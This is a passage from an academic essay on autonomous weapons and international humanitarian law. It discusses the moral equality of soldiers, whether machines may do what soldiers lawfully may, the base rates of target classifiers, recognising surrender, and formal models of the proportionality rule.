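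McMahan's morality is stricter than the law in some cases, but in principle it could also permit attacks on some civilians whom the law protects. He thinks people become liable to attack by being responsible for an unjust threat, and some civilians are more responsible than many conscripts. He expects such cases to be very rare, because most civilians contribute little to a war and an attacker can seldom tell who is responsible. Still, a designer who wanted a weapon to follow this morality exactly would have to let it fire at some people whom IHL protects.

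In an article reproduced by the Open University, McMahan admits that most people, even after hearing the objections, still don't believe that soldiers do wrong merely by fighting on the unjust side. His case against the *moral* equality of soldiers is still strong, because the bank robber example is hard to answer without supposing that war has a morality of its own. But he largely agrees with his opponents that soldiers should be *legally* equal.

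### Why the law treats both sides alike

McMahan distinguishes the "deep morality" of war, which concerns who has a right not to be killed, from the laws of war, which are conventions for limiting the damage. He does not want IHL to forbid invading soldiers from shooting defenders. Most soldiers on either side believe their cause is just, and no authority exists to correct them. If the law gave extra permissions to soldiers with a just cause, soldiers with an unjust one would use them too.

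Prosecuting soldiers only for fighting on the wrong side would also do harm. No court could give a fair trial to every member of a defeated army, and the winners would be tempted to declare their own war just and take revenge through the courts. Soldiers who expected punishment would have a reason not to surrender. They would also have less reason to spare civilians and prisoners, since obeying the rules would no longer protect them from prosecution.

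Henry Shue, a British-based political philosopher, thinks the problem is more basic than enforcement. Dill and Shue (2012), in *Limiting the Killing in War*, argue that two basic and apparently permanent features of war make it impossible to fully assess the morality of each individual's conduct, so lawmakers cannot base the rules on what each person has done to deserve attack. They would base the rules on military necessity instead. Their guiding assumption is named after the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states agreed that the only legitimate object of war was to weaken the enemy's military forces. They deliberately depart from individual rights, but still consider their proposal morally better than Walzer's or McMahan's.

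The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends the existing rules on the grounds that soldiers have to apply them while frightened, angry and badly informed, against enemies who may share few of their values. A soldier in that state can usually check for a uniform, but he can't find out whether the man wearing it volunteered or what he knew about the war.

These arguments explain two different gaps between law and morality. The law ignores the justice of the war because each side would otherwise decide the question in its own favour. It permits killing a bathing soldier because a rule protecting soldiers who are harmless for the moment would also cover those sleeping, cooking or driving to the front, and armies would probably refuse to follow it. The first reason doesn't apply to this rule, which would favour neither side and could be applied without knowing who started the war.

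McMahan argues that lawmakers who care about rights can permit killings that may amount to murder, because legally permitting wrongful killings in order to have fewer of them is very different from committing one to prevent others. A legislature that decides not to punish invading soldiers has not itself killed anyone. This defence applies less well to the designer of an autonomous weapon, who helps determine which killings the weapon will carry out.

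### Eggert's argument about machines

The philosopher Linda Eggert thinks that a permission justified in this way should extend only to human beings. In *Handle With Care* (2022), she objects to the common view that autonomous weapons would be acceptable if they could obey IHL.

1. IHL permits some morally wrongful killings. It lets an invading army kill defenders and cause civilian deaths that are not excessive.
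2. This permissiveness is justified because of what human soldiers are like and what they go through. They act under duress and with little knowledge, many are not to blame for the wrong they do, and it would be unfair to forbid blameless people to defend their lives.
3. Machines are not like this. They feel no pressure, have no life to defend, and can be neither blamed nor excused.
4. The justification therefore does not cover killings by machines. Even perfect compliance with IHL would not show that using such weapons is morally permissible.

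Anyone who accepts McMahan's account of invading soldiers will accept that IHL permits some wrongful killings. A follower of Walzer will dispute Eggert's main examples but may still agree that some lawful killings are wrong, such as shooting the cook ten minutes before the armistice. The argument can start from that narrower agreement, though there are then far fewer wrongful killings to explain.

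Even someone who accepts the moral equality of soldiers can object to autonomous weapons. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, by Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, argues that soldiers on both sides give up their right not to be attacked, as if by contract, but only to agents who can reason morally and understand the value of human life. On this view, a soldier cannot pass his permission to kill on to a machine, because it has no projects of its own and no sense of its own mortality. They offer this to explain why many people find such weapons grotesque, and don't expect it to persuade anyone who rejects the equality of soldiers. But it is unclear why the soldier would need to pass on his permission. Someone who lays an anti-tank mine keeps both the permission to kill and the responsibility for it, rather than transferring them to the mine.

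Eggert's claim about why the law is permissive is harder to defend, because human weakness is only part of the explanation. She herself mentions that it is often difficult to know which side's cause is just, and that soldiers can rarely tell which individuals have a right not to be harmed. She also notes the worry that changing the convention would destabilise a fragile system, but sets it aside. Replacing a frightened rifleman with a drone removes his fear, but it doesn't show who is in the right, stop the winning side from judging its own cause, or give the enemy a reason to accept rules that work against him. Most of Shue's and McMahan's reasons for neutral law would apply just as well to a war fought mainly by machines.

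The claim that machines lack human limits is true of fear and duress but only partly true of ignorance. An infrared sight that can't distinguish a useful sentry from a useless one gives a weapon less information than the platoon has. This lack of information doesn't excuse the machine, which can't be blamed anyway, but it does limit what anyone can reasonably require of the program. No sensor now in use could enable a weapon to follow a rule that it must spare everyone with a right not to be harmed.

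One could also object that an autonomous weapon is only a weapon. A rifle feels no fear either, yet nobody thinks a soldier loses his legal permission to kill by picking one up. The person who activates a drone may be as misinformed about the war as any infantryman, and may have checked carefully that the expected civilian harm is not excessive. Eggert anticipates this objection and answers that a justification for letting people cause certain harms does not automatically justify causing them through machines. She argues that we should first work out which harms a machine may inflict, and only then decide when people may use it.

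That answer shows that the permission needs a separate defence, but not that no defence is available. Her case is stronger if we look at the user's situation instead of the machine's nature. A soldier in a trench shoots partly to stay alive. Someone who sends out a drone from a bunker forty kilometres away, two hours before it strikes, is not usually defending himself and has had time to think. He lacks much of the soldier's excuse, but so do the crew of a long-range missile and the pilot of a remotely controlled aircraft. This version of the argument is therefore about distance and time more than autonomy, and it would support stricter rules for a good deal of modern warfare.

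Eggert doubts that a separate, stricter body of law for autonomous weapons would work. She calls different laws for different weapons "impossibly impracticable", and notes that it is hard to establish who is morally liable and to define autonomy, which comes in degrees. A commander who had both a drone and a mortar could also avoid the stricter rule by using the mortar, which might kill more people. She would prefer to give human rights a larger role in the law of armed conflict as a whole. Until that is feasible, she suggests either keeping autonomous weapons from targeting people or allowing them to use only non-lethal force against people.

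Despite these objections, a weaker version of her conclusion holds. Compliance with IHL does not prove that a weapon's use is morally acceptable, and governments that treat existing law as the whole answer overlook this. But it doesn't follow that the law should forbid machines from doing what soldiers may lawfully do.

### Programming an act and doing it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on war distinguishes what the laws of war should be from what people morally ought to do, and adds that we also need to know what to do when the two conflict. A soldier can decide when a conflict arises, but the designer of an autonomous weapon has to decide in advance, for many situations at once. One might expect the right decision to be whatever a decent soldier would do on the spot.

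In *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, Francis and Karhu (2023) reject what they call the Reduction to Acts Thesis, which holds that we may program a machine to do something in a given situation if and only if an impartial human being would be permitted to do it there. They think it is sometimes right to program a machine to do what would be wrong for a person. They argue that programming is like giving someone a disposition. It can have effects even if the situation it was meant for never comes up, and the programmer acts before knowing whom the machine will harm.

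One argument about deterrence begins with hypothetical police robots that respond to any hostage-taking by killing everyone present, including the hostages. If every potential kidnapper knew this, there would probably be no kidnappings, so it might be permissible to program the robots that way. Yet once a kidnapper had taken hostages, it would be wrong for a human operator to order the same attack.

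An army could not lawfully copy this method by advertising a weapon that takes no prisoners, because Article 40 of Additional Protocol I prohibits even threatening that there will be no survivors. But Francis and Karhu note that the argument also works in the other direction, since it can be wrong to program a machine to do what a person may permissibly do. Scharre's team could spare the girl with the goats without telling anybody in advance. If the enemy learned that a drone never fires on children, it would have a reason to send out more children as scouts. A designer who wants the drone to spare children therefore has to consider those whom this rule might put at risk, as well as the child on camera.

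Their other argument is about not knowing who the victims will be. Three unconscious patients, with blood types A, B and AB, have a disease that will develop into one of three equally likely forms. Each form spares the patient with the matching blood type and kills the other two. A drug would save the two who would have died but kill the one who would have lived. The doctor must give it to all three or to none.

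Once the form of the disease is known, giving the drug means knowingly killing one healthy patient to save two others, which most people think is wrong. Before the form is known, giving the drug lowers each patient's risk of death from two thirds to one third. Francis and Karhu conclude that a doctor may irreversibly program a machine to give the drug later, even though a person with the same information should not give it at that time.

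A critic could reply that giving the drug must be wrong now, because the doctor already knows that someone will die and that, whoever it is, giving the drug will then look wrong. Francis and Karhu answer by imagining three separate drugs, each affecting only one patient. Giving the first patient his drug halves his risk and affects nobody else, so it is clearly permissible. The same is true of the second and third patients. Giving all three drugs has exactly the same effect as giving the original one.

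The philosopher Johann Frick has proposed a test that would block this conclusion. Under his test, a procedure is acceptable only if each stage, including any carried out by a machine, can be justified, at the time it happens, to everyone it affects. Francis and Karhu reply that no person is acting when the machine acts, so only the decisions to program and deploy it need to be justified. On their view, which fits the ICRC's position that human judgement has to come no later than activation, designers and users cannot leave any responsibility with the machine.

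The example of the patients does not apply well to war. Each patient is better off, in advance, if the machine has the program, but an enemy soldier gains nothing from a drone built to hunt him, and neither do most civilians who live near him. An air-defence battery protecting a city is more like the patients' machine. Falling debris may kill a resident, but every resident's risk is lower with the battery than without it.

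Francis and Karhu also limit their conclusion to cases in which nobody can interfere with the program later. Otherwise it could be right both to install the program and to stop it from running, which would make installing it pointless. This limit excludes most of today's autonomous weapons, which have an operator who can intervene. If such a weapon is about to do something that would be wrong for a person to do, the operator should normally stop it, whatever its designer intended.

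Designers can't dismiss a disturbing case just because it is rare. Francis and Karhu describe a self-driving car with a 0.01 per cent chance of ever facing a certain kind of collision. If a company sells 100,000 of these cars, the chance that none of them will face it is only about 0.0045 per cent. The manufacturer of a widely used drone should likewise expect one of its machines to meet a child scout eventually.

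In *Autonomised harming* (2023), Eggert worries that handing harmful acts to machines might seem to make wrong acts permissible. Pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley may be wrong partly because of the attitude of the person who uses him as a tool, and a robot has no such attitude. She suggests focusing on the rights of the person pushed, which are the same whoever or whatever pushes him. Eggert thinks that machines should often have fewer permissions than people, while Francis and Karhu think that they should sometimes have more. All three agree that "do what a soldier may do" is not a reliable specification.

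A designer must therefore meet a different standard from a soldier. The designer has had years to consider the foreseeable cases and can't plead panic or lack of time. But the designer knows less than the soldier about any particular case, and has to consider how an enemy who has studied the weapon will respond.

### What a program could and could not correct

Autonomous weapons could in principle be programmed to spare more people who are lawful targets but harmless. Soldiers kill some harmless enemies because hesitating might get them killed, but a drone has no life to lose by waiting. A designer could have it hold fire on anyone who is unarmed and far from any weapon, even though shooting would be lawful. This could endanger soldiers whom the spared person might later fight, and it depends on whether the sensors can recognise a harmless person. But an army can adopt such a rule through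 its own orders, without a new treaty, and the rule would be the same for either side in a war.

No such rule is available for the justice of the war. A designer who took McMahan's view of proportionality literally would give the program a variable J, equal to 1 if the army using the weapon has a just cause and 0 if it does not. When J is 0, the program may not kill defenders or accept any civilian deaths, except perhaps to prevent an atrocity. No camera or radar can measure J, so someone has to enter it. Every government, including the aggressor's, would enter 1, and every weapon would behave as if the rule did not exist. The designer couldn't set the value at the factory either, because the same model might be used to defend one country this year and invade another the next.

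A program could not assess the moral responsibility of each person it detects. A volunteer who knows his government is lying and a conscript who believes it may look identical through a sight. McMahan doesn't expect human soldiers to tell them apart, and says those fighting for a just cause must presume the enemy soldiers they face are responsible for the threat they pose.

The value of J could perhaps come from outside the army. McMahan proposes an impartial international court that would rule on whether a war is lawful, preferably before or during the war. He hopes that soldiers could rely on its rulings and that the law might eventually stop treating both sides alike. A program could easily take such a ruling as input, but the government that lost the case would still control the weapons and would have to let the program use the ruling.

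## Who may be attacked: turning a legal status into a classification

IHL does not require a weapon to determine which side has a just cause, so a designer can leave that question out of the program. But a weapon that attacks people still has to distinguish lawful targets from people the law protects, and no sensor measures that difference directly either.

### What the law depends on and what sensors measure

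In its October 2025 analysis of distinction, the ICRC lists four factors that decide whether someone is protected: status, conduct, intent and causality. Status includes whether a person belongs to the armed forces and, if so, whether they are a rifleman or a medic. Conduct is what the person is doing. Intent matters, for example, when a soldier tries to surrender. Causality separates a civilian who radios a target's position to a gun crew from one who sells the crew bread, since only the first contributes directly to the harm. A weapon's sensors detect heat, light, shape, movement, weight, sound and radio signals, and a part of the program called the classifier turns those readings into a label.

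In an example from the ICRC, a civilian steals weapons from a military base, either for the enemy or for private gain. A camera may record him perfectly as he carries crates to a truck and drives away, but it doesn't record his purpose. An intercepted phone call or the truck's turn towards enemy lines could be evidence of that purpose, but such evidence takes time to collect. By the time the truck arrives, the theft is over, and the permission to shoot him may have ended too.

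Designers therefore use a proxy, something measurable that usually goes with the legal category. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) suggests identifying enemy soldiers by a heat source the size of a human body within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. This might work on a battlefield where only the two armies remain. Elsewhere it would also pick out a shepherd who carries a rifle against wolves, a village policeman, and an army medic, who may lawfully carry a light weapon to defend patients. It would miss an unarmed army driver, who is a lawful target.

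A classifier trained by machine learning still relies on a proxy for legal status. It learns from examples that people have labelled, and someone looking at a photograph can identify a "man with a rifle" much more reliably than a "member of the enemy's armed forces". Intelligence records could supply better labels, but if a fighter and a farmer look the same in the training images, the classifier can't learn to tell them apart.

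### Scores and base rates

Most classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1 before they produce a label. The program applies the label "fighter" if the score exceeds a threshold the designer has set. Raising the threshold spares more civilians but lets more fighters go.

Suppose a drone watches a town where 1,000 people are outdoors, 50 of them fighters. Its classifier correctly labels 95 per cent of fighters and 95 per cent of civilians. On average, it flags 47.5 people correctly as fighters and another 47.5 wrongly, the latter being 5 per cent of the 950 civilians. Half the people it flags are civilians because civilians outnumber fighters by 19 to 1.

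In general, if p is the share of fighters in the population, s the share of fighters the classifier flags, and c the share of civilians it correctly leaves alone, then the chance that a flagged person is a fighter is

sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)).

With p = 0.05 and both s and c at 0.95, this comes to 0.0475 / 0.095, or one half. The result depends heavily on p, the base rate.

| Fighters among 1,000 people | Civilians among those flagged, classifier 95% right on each group | Civilians among those flagged, classifier 99% right on each group |
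|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 1% |
| 50 | 50% | 16% |
| 5 | 91% | 67% |

The same machine could therefore be fairly reliable over a trench line but hit mostly civilians over a market town. A commander who knows only its accuracy on a test range can't tell which to expect.

A confidence score has the same weakness. Suppose engineers adjust the scores on a set of test images, half of which show fighters, so that 95 per cent of the people who score 0.95 are fighters. On those images, a score of 0.95 multiplies the odds that someone is a fighter by 19, from even odds to 19 to 1. In the town, the odds start at 1 to 19, so the same score only makes them even, and the person is as likely to be a civilian as a fighter. Engineers can correct the scores if they know the share of fighters in the town, but an attacking army seldom knows it, and it changes whenever fighters leave or the market opens.

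A second sensor can help a great deal if it makes different mistakes. Two independent sensors, each right 95 per cent of the time, would both flag about 45 of the 50 fighters and only two or three of the 950 civilians. But a farmer with a long-handled tool on his shoulder may look armed on both a daylight camera and a thermal one. And although more cameras could confirm what the thief at the base was doing, they could not show whom he was acting for.

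### How much doubt is too much

Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but sets no numerical threshold for doubt. Governments have not read it to mean that any doubt rules out an attack. If they had, a weapon that relied on confidence scores could never attack a person, because no classification is completely certain. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption applies only where substantial doubt remains, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. The ICRC describes the test as whether, in the particular situation, there are "sufficient indicators to warrant an attack".

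A soldier can apply such a phrase without converting it into a percentage, but the designer of a classifier has to pick a threshold, which implies a view about how bad the two possible errors are. Suppose killing a civilian by mistake is k times as bad as letting a fighter go, and the chance that the person is a fighter is p. The expected harm of firing is then k(1 − p), and the expected harm of holding fire is p. Firing does less expected harm only if p is greater than k / (k + 1). A threshold of 95 per cent corresponds to a k of 19, and a threshold of 99 per cent to a k of 99.

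The Protocol doesn't supply a value for k. A lawyer might object that the presumption is a rule about how to treat an individual, not a basis for weighing civilians against escaped fighters at any ratio. That may be the better reading of the article, but it doesn't help the designer, because a program with a threshold of 95 per cent will behave as though somebody had chosen a k of 19.

A single threshold may also not suit every situation. If the necessary degree of certainty depends on the circumstances, a drone defending soldiers under fire could perhaps act on weaker evidence than one patrolling an empty road, where waiting endangers nobody. The designer would then need several thresholds and a way for the program or its user to choose among them.

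Clearing the threshold does not complete the legal check. *Targeting people* (2019), by the British non-profit Article 36, notes that attackers must do everything feasible to verify that their targets are not protected. If a drone has a score of 96 per cent but could safely circle for another minute to get a better view, a user who attacks without doing so can hardly claim to have done everything feasible. A specification therefore needs a rule for when to stop looking, as well as one for when the evidence is strong enough.

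### Surrender and incapacity

A classifier could identify every enemy soldier correctly and still cause unlawful attacks, because some of those soldiers will be hors de combat. Article 41 protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", but armies have never agreed on a single way to express it. The ICRC points out that France and Belgium treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. A soldier bending to lay down his rifle before raising his hands may also produce much the same sensor readings as one about to raise the rifle to fire.

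Wounds are no easier to recognise. A soldier lying still might be unconscious or taking aim. One waving his arms might be in pain or directing his comrades, and one crawling towards the enemy might be attacking or trying to surrender and find a doctor. A target profile based on movement towards the lines of the side using the weapon would include both crawling men. Any of these soldiers can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds, so even if the program labelled him correctly at first, it would have to keep checking until the last moment at which it can still call off the strike.

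Sparrow examined surrender as a question of ethics, not law. He grants that machines may learn to tell soldiers from civilians, but argues that they would still struggle with surrender because it requires recognising what people are doing and why. In his account, a soldier who surrenders intends to stop fighting and put himself in the enemy's hands, intends the enemy to know this, and intends to make it so plain that an enemy who failed to notice would be acting unreasonably. If the soldier is sincere, giving the signal is itself the surrender, much as saying "I promise" is a promise, and from then on nobody may attack him.

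Some soldiers pretend to surrender in order to kill an enemy who trusts the signal. This is perfidy, which the law forbids because it makes every later surrender less believable. If a program spared everyone with raised hands, soldiers could raise their hands whenever a drone approached and go back to their guns when it left. If the program then began to ignore raised hands, it would kill people who were really surrendering.

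Drones also usually can't take prisoners. Sparrow thinks soldiers who surrender to a machine, with no troops nearby to take them into custody, are allowed to rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time. Their enemies would then have grounds to distrust anyone who surrenders to a machine, even though nobody had broken the rules.

Sparrow expected these difficulties to last for years or decades, partly because computers in 2015 were bad at interpreting camera images. This part of his argument has weakened, because computer vision has improved greatly since then and current models can often recognise raised hands in a clear picture. Smoke, darkness and the small processors that fit in a cheap drone still make the task harder.

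His point about intentions holds however good the images are, but a designer may not need to solve that problem. The program could spare everyone who appears to surrender and accept that some will be pretending. The army would lose some effectiveness, and its own soldiers might be harmed later as a result, but it would not break the law by sparing too many people.

Sparrow describes three standards for how often a weapon may miss a genuine surrender. The most lenient is the actual record of human soldiers, some of whom are careless. The roboticist Ronald Arkin defends this standard in the wider debate about telling combatants from civilians, arguing that using machines would save lives once they make fewer such errors than soldiers do. A stricter standard is the performance of a conscientious soldier who makes every reasonable effort. The strictest is near perfection, on the grounds that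 a surrendered soldier has a right not to be attacked and that machines are not limited to human senses. Sparrow does not choose among them, but he notes that anyone who thinks we owe surrendered soldiers as much care from a robot as from a person must demand at least the conscientious soldier's performance. That view seems hard to reject, since armies already demand this performance of their own troops, whatever the troops' actual record.

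Several workarounds would reduce the need to recognise surrender. Soldiers could carry radio beacons that transmit an agreed signal, but militias probably wouldn't have them, and a soldier who had lost his could not surrender to a drone. If older signals such as raised hands remained valid, the drone would still have to recognise them. A weapon could be programmed to fire only at people who are shooting, but they would learn to stop when it came near, as they are entitled to do. A human operator could decide whether to approve each strike, but then the weapon would no longer be autonomous, and it would be useless when the enemy jammed its radio link.

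People do surrender to remote-controlled machines. According to Walsroder Zeitung's *Ukraine-Krieg* (2026), the Ukrainian army says it captured more than 250 Russian soldiers in a Donbas operation in which it landed remote-controlled ground robots behind Russian lines. The robots' operators could interpret what the Russians were doing, so the operation provides little evidence about whether a program could.

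How much this matters depends on the time between launch and impact, which Sparrow calls the length of the leash. A heavy torpedo can run for up to forty minutes, and if the target ship surrenders in the meantime, he considers its destruction a tragedy but not a crime. A person checked that particular ship before firing. On a long leash, such as a two-hour patrol along ten kilometres of road, nobody has checked whether the particular soldier in front of the weapon has surrendered. The user may know that surrenders are rare, but Sparrow doubts that this satisfies the duty of care if attackers owe that duty to each person they might kill.

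Letting weapons operate with little human supervision also raises concerns under the prohibition on fighting on the basis that there shall be no survivors. The ICRC argues that weapons that cannot recognise surrender or incapacity may violate this rule, depending on how an army uses them. The risk is greatest with swarms, which could strike many wounded or surrendering soldiers and leave nobody alive. The ICRC (2026) repeated the warning to governments in August.

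An army could reply that it never wanted this result and would gladly have bought a more capable weapon. Sparrow observes that the force of this reply depends on whether the rule only forbids denying quarter on purpose or also obliges armies to keep surrender possible. Article 40 forbids ordering that there be no survivors, and it separately forbids conducting hostilities on that basis. The second prohibition could cover an army that knows its weapons will ignore every surrender and sends them anyway.

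### Radars, tanks and borrowed trucks

Classification is much easier for objects that are military by nature, such as an air-defence radar. It has a characteristic signal, it doesn't become civilian when its crew leaves, and it has no intentions that could change its status. The ICRC also lists tanks, armoured personnel carriers, fighter aircraft and warships. Their legal classification is likely to be the same when the weapon strikes as when a person activated it, so the legal question nearly reduces to recognising a type of machine. Error rates are also lower, since a weapon set to detect the sound and shape of a particular submarine is unlikely to misidentify a merchant ship as one.

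Other objects become military objectives only through their location, purpose or use, like the ICRC's bus while it was carrying soldiers. If an army borrows a civilian truck to carry soldiers, a target profile that fits the truck also fits the trucks in which families are fleeing. According to the ICRC, activating a weapon where civilian vehicles can reasonably be expected to trigger it is an indiscriminate attack, and therefore unlawful. "Purpose" means the enemy's intended future use, which raises the same difficulty as the thief at the base, because an empty hotel looks the same whether or not the enemy plans to move in.

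Even targeting military hardware takes some judgement. Destroying it must offer a definite military advantage, and destroying a burnt-out tank no longer does. Tank crews can also surrender, but Sparrow notes that they do so by turning the turret backwards, opening the hatches and standing on or beside the vehicle, which a machine might learn to recognise. The contrast between hardware and people is one of the ICRC's reasons for proposing to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly.

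### Men digging beside a road

The scenario compendium by Persi Paoli and colleagues, published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), contains fictional military situations and legal questions about them, without answers. In one, the army of a state called Alpha is fighting the Delta Armed Group around the town of Gamma. Alpha depends on the only main road that can take sustained traffic by its armoured vehicles. Delta plants bombs along it, sometimes at night and sometimes by day, disguised as road maintenance. Alpha has too few soldiers to guard the whole road, so one option is an autonomous weapon that detects and strikes people planting bombs.

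Suppose an autonomous weapon's camera records three men with shovels beside a culvert. They dig a hole, lower a heavy cylinder into it and cover it with soil. The men could be burying a bomb or repairing a drain, and the sensor readings might be identical in both cases.

The classifier would have to rely on cues such as the time of day, the kind of vehicle, how long the men stay, and whether a wire leads away from the hole. The compendium's versions of the case differ in how well these cues work. In the favourable version, patterns of behaviour reliably separate bombers from road crews. In the adverse version, Delta deliberately imitates real maintenance. In a third, Delta keeps adapting, and the army loses confidence in the cues it has been using. An error rate measured in spring may therefore no longer hold by autumn, because the enemy is working to raise it.

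The low base rate of bomb-planting makes matters worse. Suppose 200 groups dig beside the road in a year and four of them are planting bombs. A classifier that is right 95 per cent of the time about each kind of group would flag, on average, 3.8 bombing teams and 9.8 innocent groups. Nearly three quarters of the flagged groups would be doing harmless work such as mending the road or clearing a ditch.

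Alpha could do better with information that no camera provides. The town's public works office could supply a repair schedule, but it wouldn't include a farmer unblocking a drain, and Delta might copy it. Alpha could also have the drone report the hole and send engineers to inspect it. A buried bomb usually stays where it is, so inspection will often be feasible, although it endangers the engineers and lets the men who dug the hole escape.

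The designer also has to decide what the label means. The compendium asks whether the weapon would identify its targets by biometrics, such as a face, or by conduct. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, a member of an armed group whose continuous function is to fight may be attacked even when he is not planting a bomb, so a face match to a known fighter could be enough. A villager who plants one bomb for money is a lawful target only while he takes part in hostilities. A classifier built to recognise digging would therefore miss the fighter whenever he is doing something else, while face recognition would miss the villager even as he plants the bomb.

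The presumption in Article 50 belongs to a treaty on wars between states, but Alpha is fighting a rebellion. The compendium's questions nevertheless assume a presumption of civilian status. They also cover whether the weapon keeps checking for people who become hors de combat during the operation. If the bomb went off early and left two of the diggers wounded on the ground, the program would have to detect that they were no longer targets.

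### Two different failures

Suppose the classifier correctly excludes the road crews and flags only people who are planting bombs. One of them is a thirteen-year-old boy whom Delta's fighters took from his home and ordered to dig. The compendium describes a group that rules partly by intimidation and coercion, so the case is plausible. On the ICRC's reading, the boy, like the girl with the goats, is a lawful target while he takes part, so the classification of his legal status is correct.

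This failure differs from flagging a road crew or missing a surrender. Those are errors about status, and Alpha can reduce them with sharper cameras, longer observation, the repair schedule or a higher threshold. Better sensing might also reveal that the boy is a child, since a good camera can record his height and the way he moves, though it is less likely to reveal that somebody threatened him. But even a perfect estimate of his age would change nothing in a program whose only labels are "may be attacked" and "may not be attacked". Someone would have to add age as an input and write a rule for using it, and a designer who worked only from the law of distinction would have no reason to do so. Similarly, a sensor could establish that the bathing soldier has no weapon within reach, but "may be attacked" would still be the correct label for him.

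Ordinary testing would not uncover the problem. Engineers test a classifier by comparing its labels with the right answers, which here are legal statuses. If it flags a road crew, they count that as an error and try to fix it in the next version. Flagging the boy counts as a correct detection, so each improvement in accuracy makes the weapon more likely to find him.

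## How much civilian harm is too much: turning proportionality into a number

Suppose Alpha's weapon has correctly identified three men burying a bomb, and a family is walking past them. Only the men are lawful targets, but the law permits an attack that may also kill members of the family, as long as the expected harm is not excessive in relation to the military advantage. A better classifier won't settle whether the weapon may fire, because someone still has to turn "excessive" into a numerical condition for the legal filter.

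### What the rule compares

According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, military advantage can consist only of gaining ground or destroying or weakening enemy forces. But lawyers disagree about how widely to count the advantage and the harm. Britain, Canada and many other states measure the advantage of an attack as a whole, so destroying one tank may count as part of capturing a base. Winter (2018), in *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law*, accepts this only if attackers count the harm equally widely, including lasting effects on survivors' health, which he finds states very reluctant to do. In a 2005 ruling he describes, the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission found an attack on a power station proportionate partly because it was meant to press Eritrea into a ceasefire. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* (2025) discusses a much broader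 claim, that IHL allows higher civilian casualties when Israel's survival is at stake. If a state's survival could count as the advantage of a single attack, almost no number of civilian deaths would be excessive.

Even with these boundaries settled, harm has no single unit. The philosopher Maciek Zając (2023), in *AWS compliance with the ethical principle of proportionality*, asks whether maiming five people, or making twenty families homeless, is better than killing one person. He thinks an exact answer, such as seven homeless families for one life but not eight, would be a sign of insanity. Military advantage is just as hard to measure. A tank on the road a commander has chosen for an offensive matters more to him than the same tank on a road he doesn't plan to use. If someone did devise a perfect scale for harm and another for advantage, the two would still measure different things, and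 the treaty gives no rate for converting one into the other.

### The reasonable commander

Courts judge whether expected civilian harm was excessive by what military lawyers call the reasonable commander standard. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied it at the trial of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. The tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

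*Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) gives the example of an enemy high command meeting in a hotel where civilians are present. One commander might judge that eliminating the high command justifies the expected civilian deaths, and bomb the hotel. Another, with the same information, might judge those deaths excessive and call off the attack. Both judgments can be reasonable, in which case both commanders have acted lawfully. Neither has to explain exactly how much weight they gave each additional officer or civilian.

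Zając thinks people can agree that killing a hundred civilians to destroy one tank is excessive in nearly every situation, and that killing one usually isn't. The cases in between form a large grey area, where the law mostly gives attackers the benefit of the doubt. The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, makes a disproportionate attack a war crime only if the harm would be "clearly" excessive. But the legal philosopher Adil Haque argues that morality requires attackers to hold fire unless the attack is clearly proportionate, because harming civilians is wrong unless something justifies it.

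A program has to return one answer, so its designer has to choose one value from the range a court would call reasonable. The law allows the designer to choose the most cautious value in that range. But this choice has larger consequences than one commander's judgement, because it is copied into every drone. When a hundred commanders judge for themselves, some are strict and some lenient. If the designer chooses the most lenient value in the range, every strike will follow it.

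### A model of the rule

Zurek and colleagues describe how a program could apply the law's tests one by one. They don't present a finished weapon, and they take some hard parts for granted, such as recognising who is hors de combat. The program first lists its options, each a combination of target, weapon and method of delivery. It discards options aimed at protected people or objects and predicts the results of the rest. Machine learning could do much of this. Explicit rules then test the predictions, so an investigator can later find out why an option passed.

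To compare outcomes, the program needs value functions. A value function takes a predicted outcome and returns a number for how far that outcome serves some value. Let a(r) be the military advantage of outcome r, and w(r) the civilian welfare that remains after it, which falls as harm rises. Since nobody knows which outcome will follow, the program multiplies each score by the outcome's probability and adds up the results:

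A(d) = sum over all r of P(r | d) × a(r)

W(d) = sum over all r of P(r | d) × w(r)

P(r | d) is the probability of outcome r if the program chooses option d, so A(d) and W(d) are the expected advantage and expected welfare of that option.

The model excludes outcomes that have no reasonable chance of occurring. This saves computing time but could leave out an unlikely disaster. For example, a one per cent chance of killing 300 people in a cellar adds three expected deaths, but a two per cent cut-off would exclude all three.

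The tests that matter most here concern the choice of target, proportionality and minimal harm. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers (2022), in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, states them using expected harm, H(d), in place of welfare. In both versions p is the proportionality coefficient, which sets the limit of what the program will accept. (It has nothing to do with the share of fighters in a population, for which p stood earlier.)

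| Test | Kwik and colleagues, using harm | Zurek and colleagues, using welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | Prefer x to y if A(x) ≈ A(y) and H(x) < H(y) | d passes if no other option has the same A and a higher W |
| Proportionality | d passes if H(d) / A(d) ≤ p | d passes if A(d) ≤ p × W(d) |
| Minimal harm | Choose the option with the lowest H / A | d passes if no option has a higher A × W |

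An option must also comply with weapons treaties and meet the commander's minimum goals. If no option passes every test, the program does not attack.

The 2023 version of the first test is too narrow because it requires the targets' advantage scores to be equal, while Article 57(3) applies when several targets offer a "similar" advantage. If two targets scored 80 and 81, the program could ignore the difference in danger to civilians.

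### An inequality the wrong way round

The 2023 proportionality test contains a more serious error. Zurek and colleagues define civilian welfare (W) as inversely proportional to harm (H), so we can take W to be 1/H. Suppose two attacks would each kill ten civilians, one for an advantage of 1 and the other for an advantage of 100. W is 0.1 for both, so if p is 100, p × W is 10. The almost useless attack passes because its advantage is less than 10, and the valuable one fails because its advantage is greater.

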